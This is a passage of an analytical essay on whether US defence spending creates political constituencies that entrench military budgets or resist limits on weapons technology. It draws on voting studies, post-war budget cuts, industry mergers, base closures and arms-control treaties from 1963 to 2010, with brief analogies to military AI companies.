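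After allowing for opinion, party and taxes, members from a state that received $1,000 more Pentagon money per resident wanted to spend $7.7 billion more on defence. But states seldom differ by that much. A typical difference between states, about $260 per resident, had an effect of roughly $2 billion, compared with $6 billion for a typical difference in opinion between districts. The money may also have influenced members indirectly by shaping public opinion, since voters in states with more Pentagon spending were somewhat more supportive of increases.

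Bartels dealt with only part of the reverse-causation problem. His spending figures are for 1979, so the votes of 1981 cannot have caused them, but a state that had been electing hawks to Congress for thirty years would already have had more contracts by then. His figures also cover whole states, which is a serious limit if Thorpe is right that the important differences are between districts. He also had an average of only 19 survey answers per district and had to correct for the small samples statistically.

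Bartels's results are awkward for the permanent war economy thesis because he attributes most of a large arms build-up to ordinary voters. They were responding to the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran by Iranian militants in November 1979 and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December. During the 1980 campaign, people who wanted more defence spending outnumbered those who wanted less by about 40 percentage points. But Bartels notes that much of this enthusiasm had faded by the time the House voted, and that the increases went disproportionately into big new weapons programmes whose costs would run for years. A brief public alarm could therefore create long-running programmes, each with its own constituency.

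### Party, donations and quiet support

Most studies of votes since then have found that party matters far more than local defence work. Jarvis (2001), in *The Phantom Menace*, tested this on ballistic missile defence, which Republicans had made a party cause after Reagan revived it in 1983. He suspected that floor votes were unlikely to show contractors' influence, since they are public and parties care about them, so he also counted which members cosponsored bills. Cosponsorship draws less attention because most bills never reach a vote and opponents rarely make an issue of who signed them.

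In the House, party and ideology predicted votes in the 1990s very well, and donations from defence firms' political committees made no detectable difference. Donations did predict cosponsorship. On a scale from 0 to 1, the member who received the most defence money scored about half a point higher than a member who received none, and this held within each party. But all the factors Jarvis measured together explained only about 4 percent of the variation in cosponsorship, so donations can't be the main reason members sign. Donors may also give to members who already agree with them. Jarvis thinks the money leads members who already like missile defence to work harder for it.

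Having a missile defence contractor in or near the district made no detectable difference to votes or cosponsorship. Jarvis could have missed a real effect, because he recorded only whether a district had a major contractor, and few did. But the budget history also suggests that party mattered more than contractors. In each of the six budget years from 1990 to 1995, a Democratic Congress authorised less than 90 percent of what the president had requested for missile defence, even after Bill Clinton took office and asked for less. Republicans then won Congress, and in four of the next five years it authorised more than 110 percent, a change too quick to be explained by contractors moving their laboratories.

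Work since 2020 has not changed this picture much. Seiglie and Xiang (2022), in *Explanations of Military Spending*, analysed defence votes in the 2011–2013 House and found that Republicans were much more likely to favour military spending. Peace Science Digest's *Why Do U.S. Congress Members Vote for Military Spending?* summarises their other results. Donations from the defence industry had some effect, but having a base or an arms manufacturer in the district had no clear effect. Members also supported military spending more when unemployment in their district was lower, the opposite of what we'd expect if they mainly wanted the jobs. Public opinion didn't appear to matter, unlike in 1981, when defence had been a leading election issue.

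These results do not refute Thorpe, because the two researchers recorded whether a district had a plant or base, not how much it depended on one. She could also object to holding party constant. In *How the American military economy promotes bipartisan support for large defense budgets*, Thorpe (2016) points out that Democrats in Congress supported military spending more than Republicans did in the 1950s. By the 1980s the parties had swapped places. Over those decades defence work grew in the South and West, where Republicans were gaining, while the Democrats' strongholds in the Midwest and the cities of the Northeast lost their share. If the money helped make Republicans the pro-defence party, a study that compares members of the same party misses most of the money's effect.

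Defence dollars may change how legislators vote, but this is hard to test. The South left the Democrats for many reasons besides defence contracts, and Albouy's study of close elections suggests that electing Republicans brings in defence money. A better test would compare the same member's votes before and after a plant opened or closed for reasons unrelated to Congress, which none of the studies here does.

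### What this predicts for other technologies

These studies suggest that only legislators from the few places with little other industry push hard for a technology the military buys. A member whose largest local employer makes one weapon will fight for that weapon whatever their party. Defence software is more likely to employ a few hundred engineers in a big city, where the local member probably won't notice them.

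A small group can still decide a close vote. In June 1997 the House voted 216 to 209 against an amendment to take $331 million away from the B-2 stealth bomber, so four members changing sides would have reversed the result. Thorpe's 83 reliant districts are more than enough to swing a vote that close, but far too few to win when a party is united against them. If Jarvis is right, companies without many workers in any district can still get something for their donations, mostly in how bills are drafted and sponsored, which few voters follow.

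These studies test the budget claim and not the restraint claim, since hardly any of the votes are on limiting a technology. The closest are six votes that Thorpe classed as arms sales policy. In one, in September 1993, the House voted 256 to 160 to stop the government using defence conversion funds to finance arms sales abroad. It was one of the few votes on her list that the pro-spending side lost. But the six also include votes on military training for foreign officers and on who should repair aircraft at closing depots, and none would have banned an arms sale or stopped a company developing a weapon.

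A local constituency would probably find it harder to fight a limit on a technology than a cut to an existing programme. When the House votes on a bomber, the workers who build it already know their jobs depend on the result. A limit mostly prevents work that has not started, so a member would have to guess which district would have received it.

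## What happened when military budgets were cut

Members of Congress fight for their own shipyards, but the combined effect of their efforts is visible only in the total defence budget. If defence spending creates a constituency strong enough to protect it, deep cuts should be rare. The United States has made five since 1945. Each is a rough natural experiment, an event that researchers did not arrange but can still use to compare before and after. The comparison is rough because the threat from abroad usually changed at the same time as spending.

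If an entrenched constituency keeps military spending high, the budget should fall slowly and stop well above its old level, with or without an enemy. If spending follows threats, it should rise and fall with the danger, and not fall much while the same enemy is still armed.

### Five cuts

The figures below come from the Department of Defense's *National Defense Budget Estimates for FY 2025* (2024), a yearly collection of budget statistics. They cover national defence outlays, the money the government actually paid out, including on wars. Dollar amounts are in 2017 prices.

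| Cut | Peak | Low | Fall in dollars | Year spending passed its old peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the Second World War | 1945: $1,090bn, 36.6% of GDP | 1948: $125bn, 3.9% | 89% | Never |
| After Korea | 1953: $591bn, 13.8% | 1965: $407bn, 7.1% | 31% | 1988 (35 years) |
| After Vietnam | 1968: $581bn, 9.1% | 1976: $372bn, 5.0% | 36% | 1987 (19 years) |
| After the Cold War | 1989: $596bn, 5.5% | 1998: $435bn, 3.0% | 27% | 2005 (16 years) |
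| After 2010, with the budget caps | 2010: $757bn, 4.7% | 2017: $599bn, 3.1% | 21% | Not by 2023 |

Air Force Magazine's *Three Down and One To Go* (2013) gives different figures, taken from Murdock, Crotty and Sayler's *Planning for a Deep Defense Drawdown* (2012): falls of 43 percent after Korea, 33 percent after Vietnam and 36 percent after the Cold War. These probably measure the money Congress granted, which drops sooner than the money paid out because the Pentagon keeps paying for ships and aircraft for years after Congress stops ordering them.

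The cut after 1945 is the strongest counterexample to the idea of an entrenched constituency for military spending. In 1945 the armed forces and their civilian staff made up 22 percent of the labour force, and three years later they made up less than 4 percent. The enemies had surrendered, and Republicans won Congress in November 1946 by promising a return to normal life, according to an essay from the Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank. The contractors had little reason to resist. Mullins (2025) writes in *The Myths of the Last Supper* that the government cancelled its contracts and the companies went back to whatever they had made before the war. A car maker that had built tanks had civilian customers waiting and needed its factory back to serve them. An AI company also has civilian customers, but it can sell the same model to them and to the army at once, so it has less reason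 to give up military contracts.

After the Korean War, US military spending fell 28 percent in three years. It then stayed between $407 billion and $444 billion for a decade, more than twice the $188 billion of 1950. Mullins notes that Ford and General Motors set up lasting defence divisions in those years, so a constituency for military spending was forming. But the Soviet Union also tested a hydrogen bomb in 1953 and launched the first satellite in 1957, so either that constituency or the Soviet threat could explain why spending stayed high.

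The cut after Vietnam fits neither the view that contractors keep military spending high nor the view that spending follows the threat. By 1976 the United States was spending less on defence than in 1965, before most of the build-up for the war, even though the Soviet Union had caught up in long-range missiles. The probable causes were public weariness with the war and competition from other programmes, since federal social and economic spending nearly doubled in real terms between 1968 and 1976.

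The end of the Cold War should be the cleanest test, because the main enemy disappeared. Spending did fall, but it took nine years to fall by 27 percent. The decline also began before the Soviet collapse. Mullins puts the budget's peak in 1985, when Washington was worried about its deficit. The Center for American Progress' *A Historical Perspective on Defense Budgets* counts eleven straight years of falling budgets up to 1998, under two Republican presidents and a Democrat. At the low point that year, the United States was still spending more in real terms than in any year from 1973 to 1981, when it faced the Soviet Union. A budget driven only by threats should have gone lower. Spending then rose 4 percent between 1998 and 2001, with almost all of the increase coming before the September 2001 attacks. That also looks more like the result of pressure from a constituency than a response to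 an enemy.

The latest cut began with the Budget Control Act of 2011, a deficit law that capped most annually approved spending until 2021. The Cato Institute says the act also took $110 billion out of the 2013 budget, half of it from defence, by cutting every programme except military personnel proportionally. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Coming Reductions in Discretionary Funding Will Be Larger For Non-Defense Programs* calculated that defence funding would shrink by 14 percent in real terms between 2011 and 2013. The Hoover Institution complained that the Pentagon had to bear half the cuts although it accounted for only a fifth of the federal budget. That large share strongly suggests that no constituency was able to block defence cuts.

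Once the law was in force, Congress could get round its caps because war spending didn't count towards them, and it also raised the caps several times. Lower war costs accounted for about half of the fall in the Pentagon's share of GDP between 2010 and 2017. In fiscal year 2026 Congress approved $1,009.1 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *2026 USAF USSF Almanac* (2026). At the prices the Pentagon forecast in 2024, this is around $780 billion in 2017 dollars, so spending should pass its 2010 peak once the department has paid the money out. For 2027 President Trump requested $1.5 trillion, an increase of 42 percent, and CBS News' *Trump's 2027 budget asks Congress for $1.5 trillion in defense spending* reported that the request came during a war in Iran. This fits the view in the Heritage Foundation's *Pragmatism, Populism, and How Americans Think About Investing in Defense*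 that Americans invest in defence only in reaction to an emergency. Heritage adds that the impulse "subsides abruptly", which was true in 1945 but not in the 1990s.

### Does spending ratchet upwards?

In his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*, the economist Robert Higgs, on whom Duncan and Coyne draw, compared the growth of government to a ratchet, which turns only one way. He argued that government never shrinks all the way back after a crisis, because the new agencies have staff and clients to defend them and the public has got used to a bigger government. If Higgs is right about defence, each low point in military spending should be higher than the one before.

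In dollars, each low in US military spending was mostly higher than the one before. The lows were $125 billion in 1948, then $407 billion, $372 billion, $435 billion and $599 billion, so only the cut after Vietnam took spending below the previous low. As a share of GDP, the low rose only once after 1948, when the Korean War raised it from 3.9 to 7.1 percent. The share then fell to 4.5 percent in 1979 and 2.9 percent by 1999, and it was near 3 percent in 2022.

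Which measure matters depends on what the constituency wants. Contractors need dollars, and a steady real budget keeps their factories open. But if the economy triples while the defence budget stays the same, the people who depend on that budget become a smaller part of the electorate, and the budget becomes less of a burden on taxpayers. The dollar ratchet is therefore real, but the constituency can still weaken while it holds.

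Higgs's supporters reasonably reply that spending never returned to its level before the Second World War. Defence took 1.7 percent of GDP in 1940, when rearmament had already begun, and has not fallen below 2.9 percent since. Ten years after the Soviet Union broke up, the Independent Institute published another essay on why the defence establishment was still "plowing ahead as if nothing had changed". The usual answer is that the United States had committed to defending Europe and much of Asia, and kept those commitments after its rival had gone. That is plausible, but it makes it harder to test whether spending follows threats, since commitments, like arms factories, can outlast the danger that led to them.

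These cuts also set an upper limit on *r* in the earlier model, the share of last year's budget that beneficiaries can defend once the need has passed. Spending fell by an average of 5.4 percent a year after Vietnam and 3.4 percent a year after 1989, so *r* for the whole budget was at most about 0.95 and 0.97 respectively. It was probably lower, because part of each budget still met a real need. At 0.97 a budget takes about 23 years to halve, longer than any of these cuts lasted. Defence spending in those years was very persistent but not self-reinforcing in the strict sense. But the estimate covers only years chosen because spending fell, and *r* may be higher when budgets are growing.

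### Fewer companies, much the same factories

In 1993, Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, gave a dinner for 20 to 25 leaders of the arms industry. Perry used a graph to show that the shrinking budget could not support so many companies, and he encouraged them to merge. Norman Augustine, who ran the aerospace firm Martin Marietta, later called the dinner the Last Supper. Martin Marietta merged with Lockheed, and the combined firm then absorbed Loral. Brookings' *Merger Mania* lists other deals: Northrop outbid Martin Marietta for the aircraft maker Grumman and then bought Westinghouse's defence division, and Hughes took over General Dynamics' missile business.

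The Pentagon reimbursed companies for some of their restructuring costs. Mullins reports that people called the policy "payoffs for layoffs" because the mergers led to firings. The reimbursement was a kind of side payment, money that a government gives to those who would lose from a policy so that they accept it. It went to the companies rather than to the workers who lost their jobs.

Accounts differ on how many major defence firms disappeared after the Cold War. Hot Air's *Trump, Ike, and the myth of the military-industrial complex* (2020) quotes Christian Brose, a former staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, who counted 107 when the Cold War ended and five by the end of the 1990s. In 2022 the Pentagon also gave a final count of five, but from a starting number of 51 aerospace and defence prime contractors. The Pentagon's figure is safer because it at least covers a stated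 type of firm. Many smaller contractors also remained. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Distillation of the Defense Industry* reported in the late 1990s that the top five contractors received a little over a quarter of procurement money, about as much as the next 95 put together.

Hot Air takes the count as proof of weakness, since a formidable military-industrial complex would have saved more of its members. But the dinner probably mattered less than its reputation suggests. Mullins cites a 1989 study that found that the number of companies supplying the Pentagon in key sectors fell from 118,489 to 38,007 between 1982 and 1987, during Reagan's budget boom. She also cites later statistical work by Ryan Brady and Victoria Greenfield, who concluded that the industry would have consolidated with or without the Pentagon's approval. Other American industries were going through a wave of mergers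 at the time.

The mergers also closed little production capacity. According to *Eliminating Excess Defense Production*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Lockheed Martin still had all three of its original aircraft lines open, in California, Texas and Georgia, and its defence workforce had hardly changed. Defence contractors overall employed almost 600,000 more people than at their Cold War low in 1976. In *Restructuring the U.S. Defense Industry*, Gholz and Sapolsky blame the excess capacity on Congress's "pork barrel instincts" and say the post-Cold War cuts were milder than most people believe. In *Defense Monopoly*, Sapolsky and Gholz argue that the big firms had too much political leverage for the market to decide which plants should close.

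This fits the voting evidence. A member of Congress isn't hurt when a factory changes owners, as long as it stays open. Job losses were much heavier among people the government employed directly. Soldiers and the Pentagon's civilian staff fell from 2.6 percent of the labour force in 1989 to 1.5 percent in 1999. Ammunition was an exception. Mullins reports that between 1990 and 2001 the number of government facilities fell from 28 to 13 and contractor facilities from 163 to 69.

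### How Congress closed its own bases

The United States closed many military bases, even though bases are what members of Congress fight hardest to protect. Congress managed this by giving up its usual control over closures. An independent commission drew up a list, the president had to accept or reject all of it, and the closures went ahead unless Congress voted down the whole list. No member could trade a vote to save one base. A member whose base was on the list could vote against it, knowing that the majority, whose bases were safe, would let it through.

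*Defense Industrial Policy Myths* counts five such commission reviews since the end of the Cold War. Four came between 1988 and 1995, when budgets were falling, and the fifth in 2005. During the 2010s the Pentagon asked for another round several times and Congress refused, so the method depends on legislators agreeing each time to limit their own power.

The base closure commissions are the best evidence in this history that procedure can defeat a constituency. Communities with bases were no weaker politically in 1991 than in 1985, but they lost because Congress now had to accept or reject a whole list of closures instead of deciding on each base separately, and few members stood to lose from the list.

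### Weapons that died and weapons that didn't

Thorpe claims that weapons production lines survived the end of the Cold War. Taken strictly, this would mean that Congress ended none of them, and some evidence supports it. In 1989 Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, tried to cancel the V-22, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. *Watching the Defense Department’s Waste Line*, by an analyst at the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, describes how the Marines and their allies in Congress kept the programme going until Cheney gave in during the 1992 election campaign. Mullins adds that the Reagan and Clinton administrations preferred to stretch programmes out over more years instead of cancelling them, and that the Clinton administration revived some that Cheney had tried to cancel. The American Prospect reported that in the mid-1990s the Republican Congress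 added $11 billion to the military budget in one year, mainly for Cold War systems such as the B-2 bomber and the Seawolf submarine.

The Pentagon has cancelled plenty of weapons all the same. POGO's list includes:

- the A-12, a navy attack plane that Cheney killed in 1991 after the navy had spent $5 billion;
- the Comanche helicopter, after $9.8 billion;
- the Future Combat Systems, a family of army vehicles, after $20.7 billion;
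- the DDG-1000 destroyer, of which the navy planned 32 and bought three.

In the decade after September 2001, the Pentagon cancelled 28 programmes on which it had already spent $75 billion. Not finishing them saved an estimated $371 billion.

These cases contradict Thorpe less than they seem to. Most of the cancelled weapons were still in development, and no town yet depended on building them in quantity. Defence secretaries, not Congress, made the cuts, mostly because the money had run out. The destroyer is a harder case because three were built. Its cost per ship rose from under $1.5 billion to $7.5 billion as the planned fleet shrank from 32 to 24, then seven, then three. But the navy went back to ordering its older Arleigh Burke destroyers, so the shipyards kept working, as Kurth's follow-on imperative would predict. The B-2 comes closest to refuting the strict version of the claim. The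 air force had planned to buy 132 and received 21, even though the bomber's supporters won a close House vote in 1997.

A production line seems to protect a weapon from cancellation. Before it has one, a defence secretary short of money can cancel it, though that angers some engineers and wastes a lot of money already spent. Afterwards, the secretary has to overcome opposition from every district that makes a part. The $11 billion that Congress added in the mid-1990s was about 4 percent of that year's defence outlays, enough to rescue particular production lines but not to reverse the decline in total spending.

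### A shifting balance, and a giant that fell

Gholz and Sapolsky reject the idea of a single military-industrial complex that gets what it wants. Their later work on weapons buying describes three groups with different aims: companies that want orders, armed services that want particular weapons, and legislators who want work for their districts. No group can secure a purchase alone, and the balance between them changes from case to case. The V-22 aircraft survived because the Marines and Congress both wanted it. The army supported the Crusader howitzer, but Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld cancelled it in 2002 because he thought it belonged to an obsolete kind of war.

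A few legislators can still benefit from this system. Davis (2014), in *Politics and Defense Capabilities*, describes how one Texas congressman added $7.95 million to the defence budget over four years for Digital Fusion, a small contractor that had given $24,000 to his campaign. Both sides denied any connection. Davis concludes that local jobs usually explain why Congress alters military programmes, whatever reasons members give. He was a serving Marine officer with considerable faith in the Pentagon's own choices, and he chose which cases to study. The sums are also tiny next to a defence bill of $461 billion, and lobbying like this affects who gets the money much more than how much is spent.

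The aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright is the best-known test of whether a defence contractor can count on survival. According to HistoryNet, it held more defence contracts during the Second World War than any company except General Motors, and used lobbyists, legislators and influential friends to get its way. It employed 180,000 workers and built 143,000 aircraft engines. After the war it failed to sell any of its new aircraft designs to the military, and its airplane division closed in March 1951.

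The Korean War was then under way, and defence spending rose from $188 billion in 1950 to $304 billion in 1951 and $570 billion in 1952. If size and connections were enough to win contracts, the Pentagon would have found Curtiss-Wright something to build. Gholz (2000) used the histories of Curtiss-Wright's three divisions to compare four explanations of who won Cold War contracts: a military-industrial complex, the pull of new technology, free-market competition, and the strategic and bureaucratic aims of the armed services. The services' aims fitted best, because they wanted better aircraft than Curtiss-Wright could design, and other firms could supply them.

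One failure can't show how often political protection works, especially since Gholz chose a company he knew had collapsed. The list of leading aerospace suppliers changed very little during the Cold War, which is why many writers believed in the military-industrial complex. Still, the case suggests that the constituency protects spending better than it protects any one supplier. An AI company that sells to the Pentagon could lose its place to a rival with a better model even if the defence AI budget did not fall.

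### Cutting is not forbidding

American defence spending falls when a war ends, and sometimes when voters tire of it or Congress worries about the deficit. It fell fast after 1945 and after Korea and more slowly in the three cuts since, but it has never again come near its pre-Korea level in dollars. None of these five cuts limited a technology. After Cheney cancelled the A-12, the navy and its contractors were still free to design another stealth aircraft. Fights over what anyone may build, such as those over nuclear testing and missile defence, are a closer comparison for limits on frontier AI.

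## How limits on military technology were won or lost

Governments have sometimes given up developing, testing or holding a kind of weapon. In five American cases between 1963 and 2010, we know who stood to lose, what they did about it and what they got in return. New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty, fits this description least well because it capped the number of weapons but didn't stop work on new ones. But it also involved the most open bargaining over money.

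### The partial test ban of 1963

The Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. President John F. Kennedy's negotiators had first tried to ban underground tests too, but *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Medalia, 2009) explains that the talks in Moscow broke down over how to monitor them.

The treaty threatened the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore, which would lose some of their experiments, and the armed services, which wanted better warheads. The Joint Chiefs of Staff could probably have persuaded the Senate to reject it, but they offered to support it on four conditions, known as the safeguards. The government had to run a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme of underground tests, keep the laboratories good enough to attract scientists, stay ready to resume tests in the atmosphere, and get better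 at detecting Soviet tests. Time reported that the safeguards also mattered a great deal to Henry Jackson, one of the Senate's most influential Democrats on nuclear weapons.

Kennedy agreed to all four in a letter to the Senate's leaders. Medalia credits the letter with winning over Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, and with him the Senate, which approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

The treaty ended the American and Soviet fallout that had frightened the public, but it hardly slowed weapons development. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty, all underground, than before it. According to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, underground testing continued for three more decades. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, argues that the treaty helped the superpowers develop arms by making underground tests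 routine. A Pentagon official told the Senate in 1971 that without the tests since 1963, the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles might have been a fraction as effective.

One of the four promises was to stay ready to test in the atmosphere. This was expensive, so in 1976 President Gerald Ford reduced the promise to keeping a "basic capability", and in 1993 Congress barred any spending on it.

### The comprehensive test ban

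Congress halted American nuclear tests before a president asked the Senate to approve a treaty banning all nuclear explosions. In 1992 it attached a nine-month halt to a spending law for energy and water projects, and President George H. W. Bush signed it. The halt was still in place when Medalia wrote in 2009. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which President Bill Clinton signed in 1996, would have made it permanent.

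The laboratories again had the most to lose, since they relied on testing to prove that their designs worked. This time Congress compensated them before the treaty, by creating the Stockpile Stewardship Program in 1993. The program pays the laboratories to check ageing warheads with computer simulations and other methods that need no nuclear explosion. By the time of the Senate vote it cost $4.5 billion a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decline of the Nuclear Stockpile*. In 1995 Clinton also made his support for a ban conditional on six safeguards, an updated version of Kennedy's.

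The laboratories neither campaigned against the treaty in 1999 nor gave it the clear endorsement that Clinton needed. *Stockpile Stewardship Tests Weapons By Computer, Not Explosions* (Ellis, 1999), a State Department report on one of the hearings, describes the top laboratory scientists as siding with the administration against Republican senators. But the senators pointed out that the laboratory directors sounded less sure of the stewardship programme than the energy secretary did. Some former directors opposed the treaty outright.

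Six former defence secretaries, all of whom had served Republican presidents, also opposed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. In a letter read out in a *Senate Floor Speech*, they predicted that confidence in the weapons "would inevitably decline". James Schlesinger, who had run both the Defense and Energy Departments, thought the stewardship programme, intended to maintain the weapons without test explosions, might begin to halt that decline only around 2010.

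The Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. Approval needed 67 votes in favour. All but four Republicans voted against it, including Pete Domenici of New Mexico, home of Los Alamos, who had done as much as anyone in Congress to fund the stewardship programme.

Party predicts senators' votes on the treaty much better than having a weapons laboratory in their state does. Domenici, a Republican, voted against it, but New Mexico's other senator, a Democrat, voted for it, and so did both senators from California, where Livermore is. The timing of the compensation probably didn't help Clinton. The laboratories already had their programme, and rejecting the treaty did not put it at immediate risk, so the money gave doubtful senators no reason to vote yes.

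### New START and the missile states

President Barack Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START in April 2010. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine (2010), the treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed launchers (missiles and bombers), and 800 launchers in all.

People in Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming had the most to lose from a lower limit on launchers. Air force bases in these thinly populated states ran 450 Minuteman missiles, and the limit put some of them at risk. Thorpe's theory is about places like these, where a base is a large employer and little could replace it. The three states' senators worked together across party lines to protect the missiles.

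While negotiators were still finishing the treaty, a much larger group of senators, all 40 Republicans and the independent Joe Lieberman, wrote to Obama. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, they said they could not support further cuts without a significant programme to modernise the nuclear arsenal. Since 34 senators can block a treaty, Obama had to take them seriously.

Obama offered money from the start. With the treaty, he sent Congress a ten-year plan to spend $80 billion on warheads and the factories and laboratories that support them, and another $100 billion on the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes Linton Brooks, who ran the warhead agency before Obama took office, as saying "I'd have killed for that budget".

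Jon Kyl of Arizona, the second-ranking Senate Republican, wanted more than Obama had pledged. He denied setting a price, but said the commitment he sought could cost up to $10 billion more, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Senator Sets Terms for Backing New START*. Obama agreed to ask for $4.1 billion more over five years. Kyl still opposed a vote that year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

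By December Obama's ten-year plan for the warhead complex came to over $85 billion. Two days before the vote, he confirmed the commitment in a letter to Lamar Alexander, a Tennessee Republican (Congressional Record 2010). Kyl meanwhile proposed an amendment requiring the president to certify that he would speed up work on a new plutonium laboratory at Los Alamos and a new uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee (Congressional Record 2010).

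The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26. If every senator had voted, Obama would have needed nine Republicans, and he got 13. Both Tennessee senators voted yes, but Kyl voted no. According to the Congressional Record, Johnny Isakson, a Georgia Republican who voted yes, thanked the treaty's managers on the floor for amendments on modernisation and missile defence, which he called the two contentious points.

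The senators from the missile states split by party over the New START treaty, although all six had missiles to protect. The four Democrats from Montana and North Dakota voted for it, and the two Republicans from Wyoming voted against it. They had more success afterwards in shaping how the treaty was carried out. In 2014 the Pentagon decided to take 50 missiles out of service to meet the treaty's limits, but it kept the empty silos in working order and closed none of the three bases. Congress had by then barred it from spending money on a study of closing silos. When the treaty expired in February 2026, the air force was developing a new missile, Sentinel, for the same three bases.

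It is hard to say how much spending Obama's critics extracted in exchange for the treaty. The amount lies somewhere between the increase from $80 billion to just over $85 billion, about 6 percent, and everything in the plan. The warheads and factories were old, so any president would have spent a good deal on them. Obama also did not deliver the whole plan. His administration postponed the Los Alamos building in 2012 and later abandoned it.

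### Biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence. Unlike the other four limits, this one did not need a Senate vote or another country's agreement.

The losers were the army scientists at Fort Detrick in Maryland, who developed the germ weapons, and the staff of the Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, who made them. In a White House review, the Joint Chiefs argued for keeping the ability to produce the weapons, but the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, opposed this. Germ weapons were slow and unpredictable, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon's advisers also worried that American research would show poorer countries a cheap way to kill large numbers of people.

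In 1971 Nixon went to Fort Detrick to announce that part of it would become a cancer research centre, and the production plant at Pine Bluff became a laboratory for testing the safety of chemicals. The army also kept its defensive research, so some of the scientists could stay in the same field.

The United States had destroyed its biological weapons stocks by 1973. In 1975 it joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which made the ban on these weapons international. The Soviet Union also joined but secretly built a much larger programme of its own.

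Nixon's announcement also covered chemical weapons, but he gave up much less of those. He promised not to use lethal ones first, and the army kept its stockpile. Officers thought chemical weapons were more useful in battle than biological ones, and a bigger organisation depended on them, so we can't tell from this contrast which reason saved the stockpile. It does suggest that Nixon could give up biological weapons completely because few influential people wanted to keep them.

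### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans developing, making, holding and using chemical weapons. It regulates private business much more than the other four limits do, because the ingredients of nerve gas and mustard gas also go into pesticides, medicines and ballpoint pen ink. Companies must report what they make and sometimes must let international inspectors in.

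According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), American chemical companies that had made poison gas during the First World War lobbied successfully against the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned its use. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975. By then, the public outcry over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange in Vietnam had persuaded the companies that military work could ruin their image.

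In 1978 the chemical companies' main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, backed a global ban on chemical weapons. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, it did so because the companies no longer made these weapons and so had no money at stake, preferred to help write the rules, and wanted the good publicity.

Chemical companies strongly influenced the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which let them agree in advance what inspectors may see and cover sensitive equipment. In 1991 the industry asked negotiators to extend inspections to many more kinds of plant around the world, partly to spread the burden beyond Western companies. The American government first favoured the idea and then narrowed it, because it did not want routine inspections at its own secret military sites. The civilian industry therefore wanted broader inspections than the government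 did.

In return for accepting the limit, the companies mainly gained a say in its terms. They also had a commercial reason to want the Senate to ratify the treaty. William Reinsch, a Commerce Department official, warned at a Senate hearing in April 1997, published as *Chemical Weapons Convention*, that countries inside the treaty would have to restrict chemical trade with countries outside it. The industry exported more than $60 billion a year, so for its largest firms staying out was riskier than joining.

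Frederick Webber, the association's president, told the senators that his industry had $365 billion in sales and 1.1 million workers and made no chemical weapons. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested that the industry was motivated by the prospect of selling more dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. Webber told the committee that such accusations outraged him. Reinsch said existing export controls on those countries would stay.

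The business opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) included Kevin Kearns, who spoke for medium-sized family firms. He said inspections could cost a company between $10,000 and $500,000, and argued that big companies supported the treaty because they could afford the paperwork and their smaller rivals could not. Olson's logic would predict this split, but the evidence is mixed. *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* lists a trade group of more than 260 mostly small chemical firms among the supporters.

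Some opponents were wrong about what the treaty covered. Wayne Spears, who employed 1,100 people making plastic pipe fittings, said he had written more than 10,000 letters against it. Senator Joe Biden later said that Spears's company would not be inspected. The Commerce Department expected inspectors to visit about 40 American plants a year.

The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 later that month.

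### Blocking a limit or charging for it

| Limit | Who stood to lose | What they did | What they received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Weapons laboratories and armed services | Named four conditions | Underground testing and laboratory funding | Approved 80–19 |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1999 | Weapons laboratories | Gave testimony that both sides could use | A stewardship programme, $4.5bn a year, years before the vote | Refused 48–51, though the halt in testing continued |
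| New START, 2010 | Missile bases | Senators defended the silos while others bargained for warhead money | Bases and silos kept; a warhead plan of over $85bn | Approved 71–26 |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Army laboratories | Joint Chiefs objected inside the government | Civilian research at the same sites | The president's decision, no vote |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Chemical companies open to inspection | Large firms helped write the rules | Protection of trade secrets | Approved 74–26 |

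More of these limits on technology should have failed if military constituencies could block them. Only the comprehensive test ban failed, and party affiliation and doubts about the warheads explain that vote better than laboratory jobs do. But a strong constituency may keep a limit from being proposed at all, which leaves no vote to count. Nixon's decision to keep the chemical stockpile may be one such case.

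The other reading is that constituencies accept a limit in exchange for concessions. This fits 1963 and 2010 well. Medalia explains why it might be common. Senators who have heard the arguments for and against a treaty seldom change their minds, but they can bargain over safeguards. The president then wins enough votes by promising programmes in areas the treaty does not cover. A president with a reputation for being soft on defence probably has to promise more. Nixon, who had no such reputation, gave up a whole class of weapons while promising very little in return.

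Most of the 41 senators who wrote to Obama had no warhead factory in their state, and Kyl represented Arizona, not Tennessee or New Mexico. They may have asked for modernisation because they believed that a smaller arsenal had to be more reliable. If so, their views on defence mattered more than weapons jobs did, and the New START money is weaker evidence for the permanent war economy than it looks.

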